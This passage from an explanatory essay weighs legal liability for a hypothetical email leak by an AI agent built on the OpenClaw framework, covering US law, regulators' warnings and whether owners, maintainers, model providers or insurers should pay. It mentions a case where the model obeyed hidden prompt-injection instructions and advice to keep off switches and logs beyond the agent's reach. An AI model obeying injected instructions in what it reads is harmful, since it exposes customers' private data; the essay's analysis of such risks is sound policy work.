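### The United States

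If Fennel were in Ohio, its duties would depend much more on what the emails contained. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has a data breach notification law, but many cover only particular details, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. A leak of emails about kitchen cabinets might not require any notice, even if they revealed when a house would be empty. Notice could be required if a customer had emailed a card number.

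The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which may include weak security or a broken privacy promise. Customers can also sue, but in federal court they have to show concrete harm, and fear that someone may misuse an email is often not enough. As in Europe, the MIT licence would make it hard for the firm to recover anything from OpenClaw's maintainers.

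### Government warnings and restrictions

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned about the security risks of OpenClaw and similar agents and urged people not to use them on systems with private or confidential data. A Dutch minister, Aerdts, repeated that advice in April in a written parliamentary exchange with Zwinkels, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026). Aerdts also listed uncertainty about who is responsible for an assistant's actions as a risk. Aerdts said the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an agent that writes to people to make sure they know they are dealing with AI.

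The head of Britain's data protection authority was less worried and called agents a concern for the future, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. The Dutch authority may have had more reason to act early, because ordinary chatbots were already causing leaks. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* reports that the authority was receiving more breach notices about staff who used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot at work. Those are commercial products from large companies, so leaks are not limited to experimental frameworks.

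China went furthest. In March it restricted the use of OpenClaw by government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Officials had warned that its weak default settings could let attackers in, according to Digital Watch's *Security warning issued over OpenClaw AI agent*. Draft guidelines from later that month, described by Freshfields, advise users to run such agents away from their everyday devices, encrypt stored keys and approve risky actions by hand. They also advise companies to keep a register of approved agents and scan their networks for unapproved ones. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology centres were offering support to businesses that build on OpenClaw.

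Singapore's IMDA issued milder guidance in May. It advised against using the open-source version for critical systems, financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and told users to add the missing safeguards themselves. It also advised keeping the off switch, network rules and logs where the agent can't change them. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner made similar recommendations, including human control over decisions to send data out.

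Apart from China's restrictions, nearly all of this is advice. Freshfields calls Hong Kong's statement and the other non-binding guidance a "sticking plaster". But advice can still affect a case like Fennel's, because a firm that ignores a data protection authority's public warning to keep OpenClaw away from private data will find it harder to argue that its security was adequate. Fennel is in Ireland and the warning was Dutch, but both countries apply the same regulation.

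### Who should pay

Current law puts most of the cost on Fennel, and there is a good case for that. The firm decided to connect its mailbox to the agent, it alone knew what the emails contained, and it gained the time the agent saved. It could have used a separate mailbox with only new enquiries. Steinberger's rule of one trusted person per agent would also have barred strangers from writing to the agent. If owners didn't have to pay for leaks, they would have less reason to take these precautions.

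This argument assumes that the owner understood the choice. IMDA says that accepting OpenClaw's risks should be "an intentional decision", not the result of overlooked defaults. After reading that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults", a kitchen firm could easily have missed that its agent could run any command. The case against Fennel is therefore strong if it opened the agent to strangers, but weaker if it only kept the default settings.

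The maintainers are better placed to deal with defaults because they can change one setting for everybody, whereas each owner has to discover the problem separately. NanoClaw shows that a framework can start its agents in containers and still be useful. On this view, people who set an unsafe default and know that businesses use the program share the blame for any resulting harm.

But making the maintainers pay damages could do more harm than good. A leak as large as Fennel's might cost €120,000, and a foundation with ten paid staff couldn't survive many of those. The code would remain available under its licence, so people would go on using copies that nobody maintained. A duty to ship safe defaults would avoid most of this problem, because the foundation could meet it by changing the software. The Cyber Resilience Act requires safe defaults from manufacturers but not from stewards. Exempting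 stewards makes sense for a small library whose author is unpaid, but less sense for a finished program that strangers install on their main computers and that has paid developers and corporate donors.

A third view is that the model providers should pay. Anthropic earns money from every call, including the ones that leak data, and could spread the cost of leaks over all its customers by raising prices slightly. It is also the only party that can train the model to resist prompt injection. This argument is reasonable in the case where Claude obeyed the hidden instructions. In the other three cases, Anthropic would be paying for a setting, a coding mistake or a script that it couldn't see.

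Providers would also react to such a rule. Anthropic could most easily reduce its risk by refusing all outside harnesses, which would leave its own products with less competition. Even for prompt injection, blame is hard to divide. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's resistance depends partly on the harness, so a court couldn't assume that a successful attack was the model's fault.

Insurance could fill part of the gap without settling the argument. An insurer could ask Fennel whether the sandbox was on and whether the agent had its own mailbox, then charge more if either answer was no. That would give the owner of a small firm a reason to check the agent's settings, which neither the MIT licence nor Anthropic's usage policy provides. Insurance would also matter to the 600 customers, since a right to compensation is worth little if the firm can't pay.
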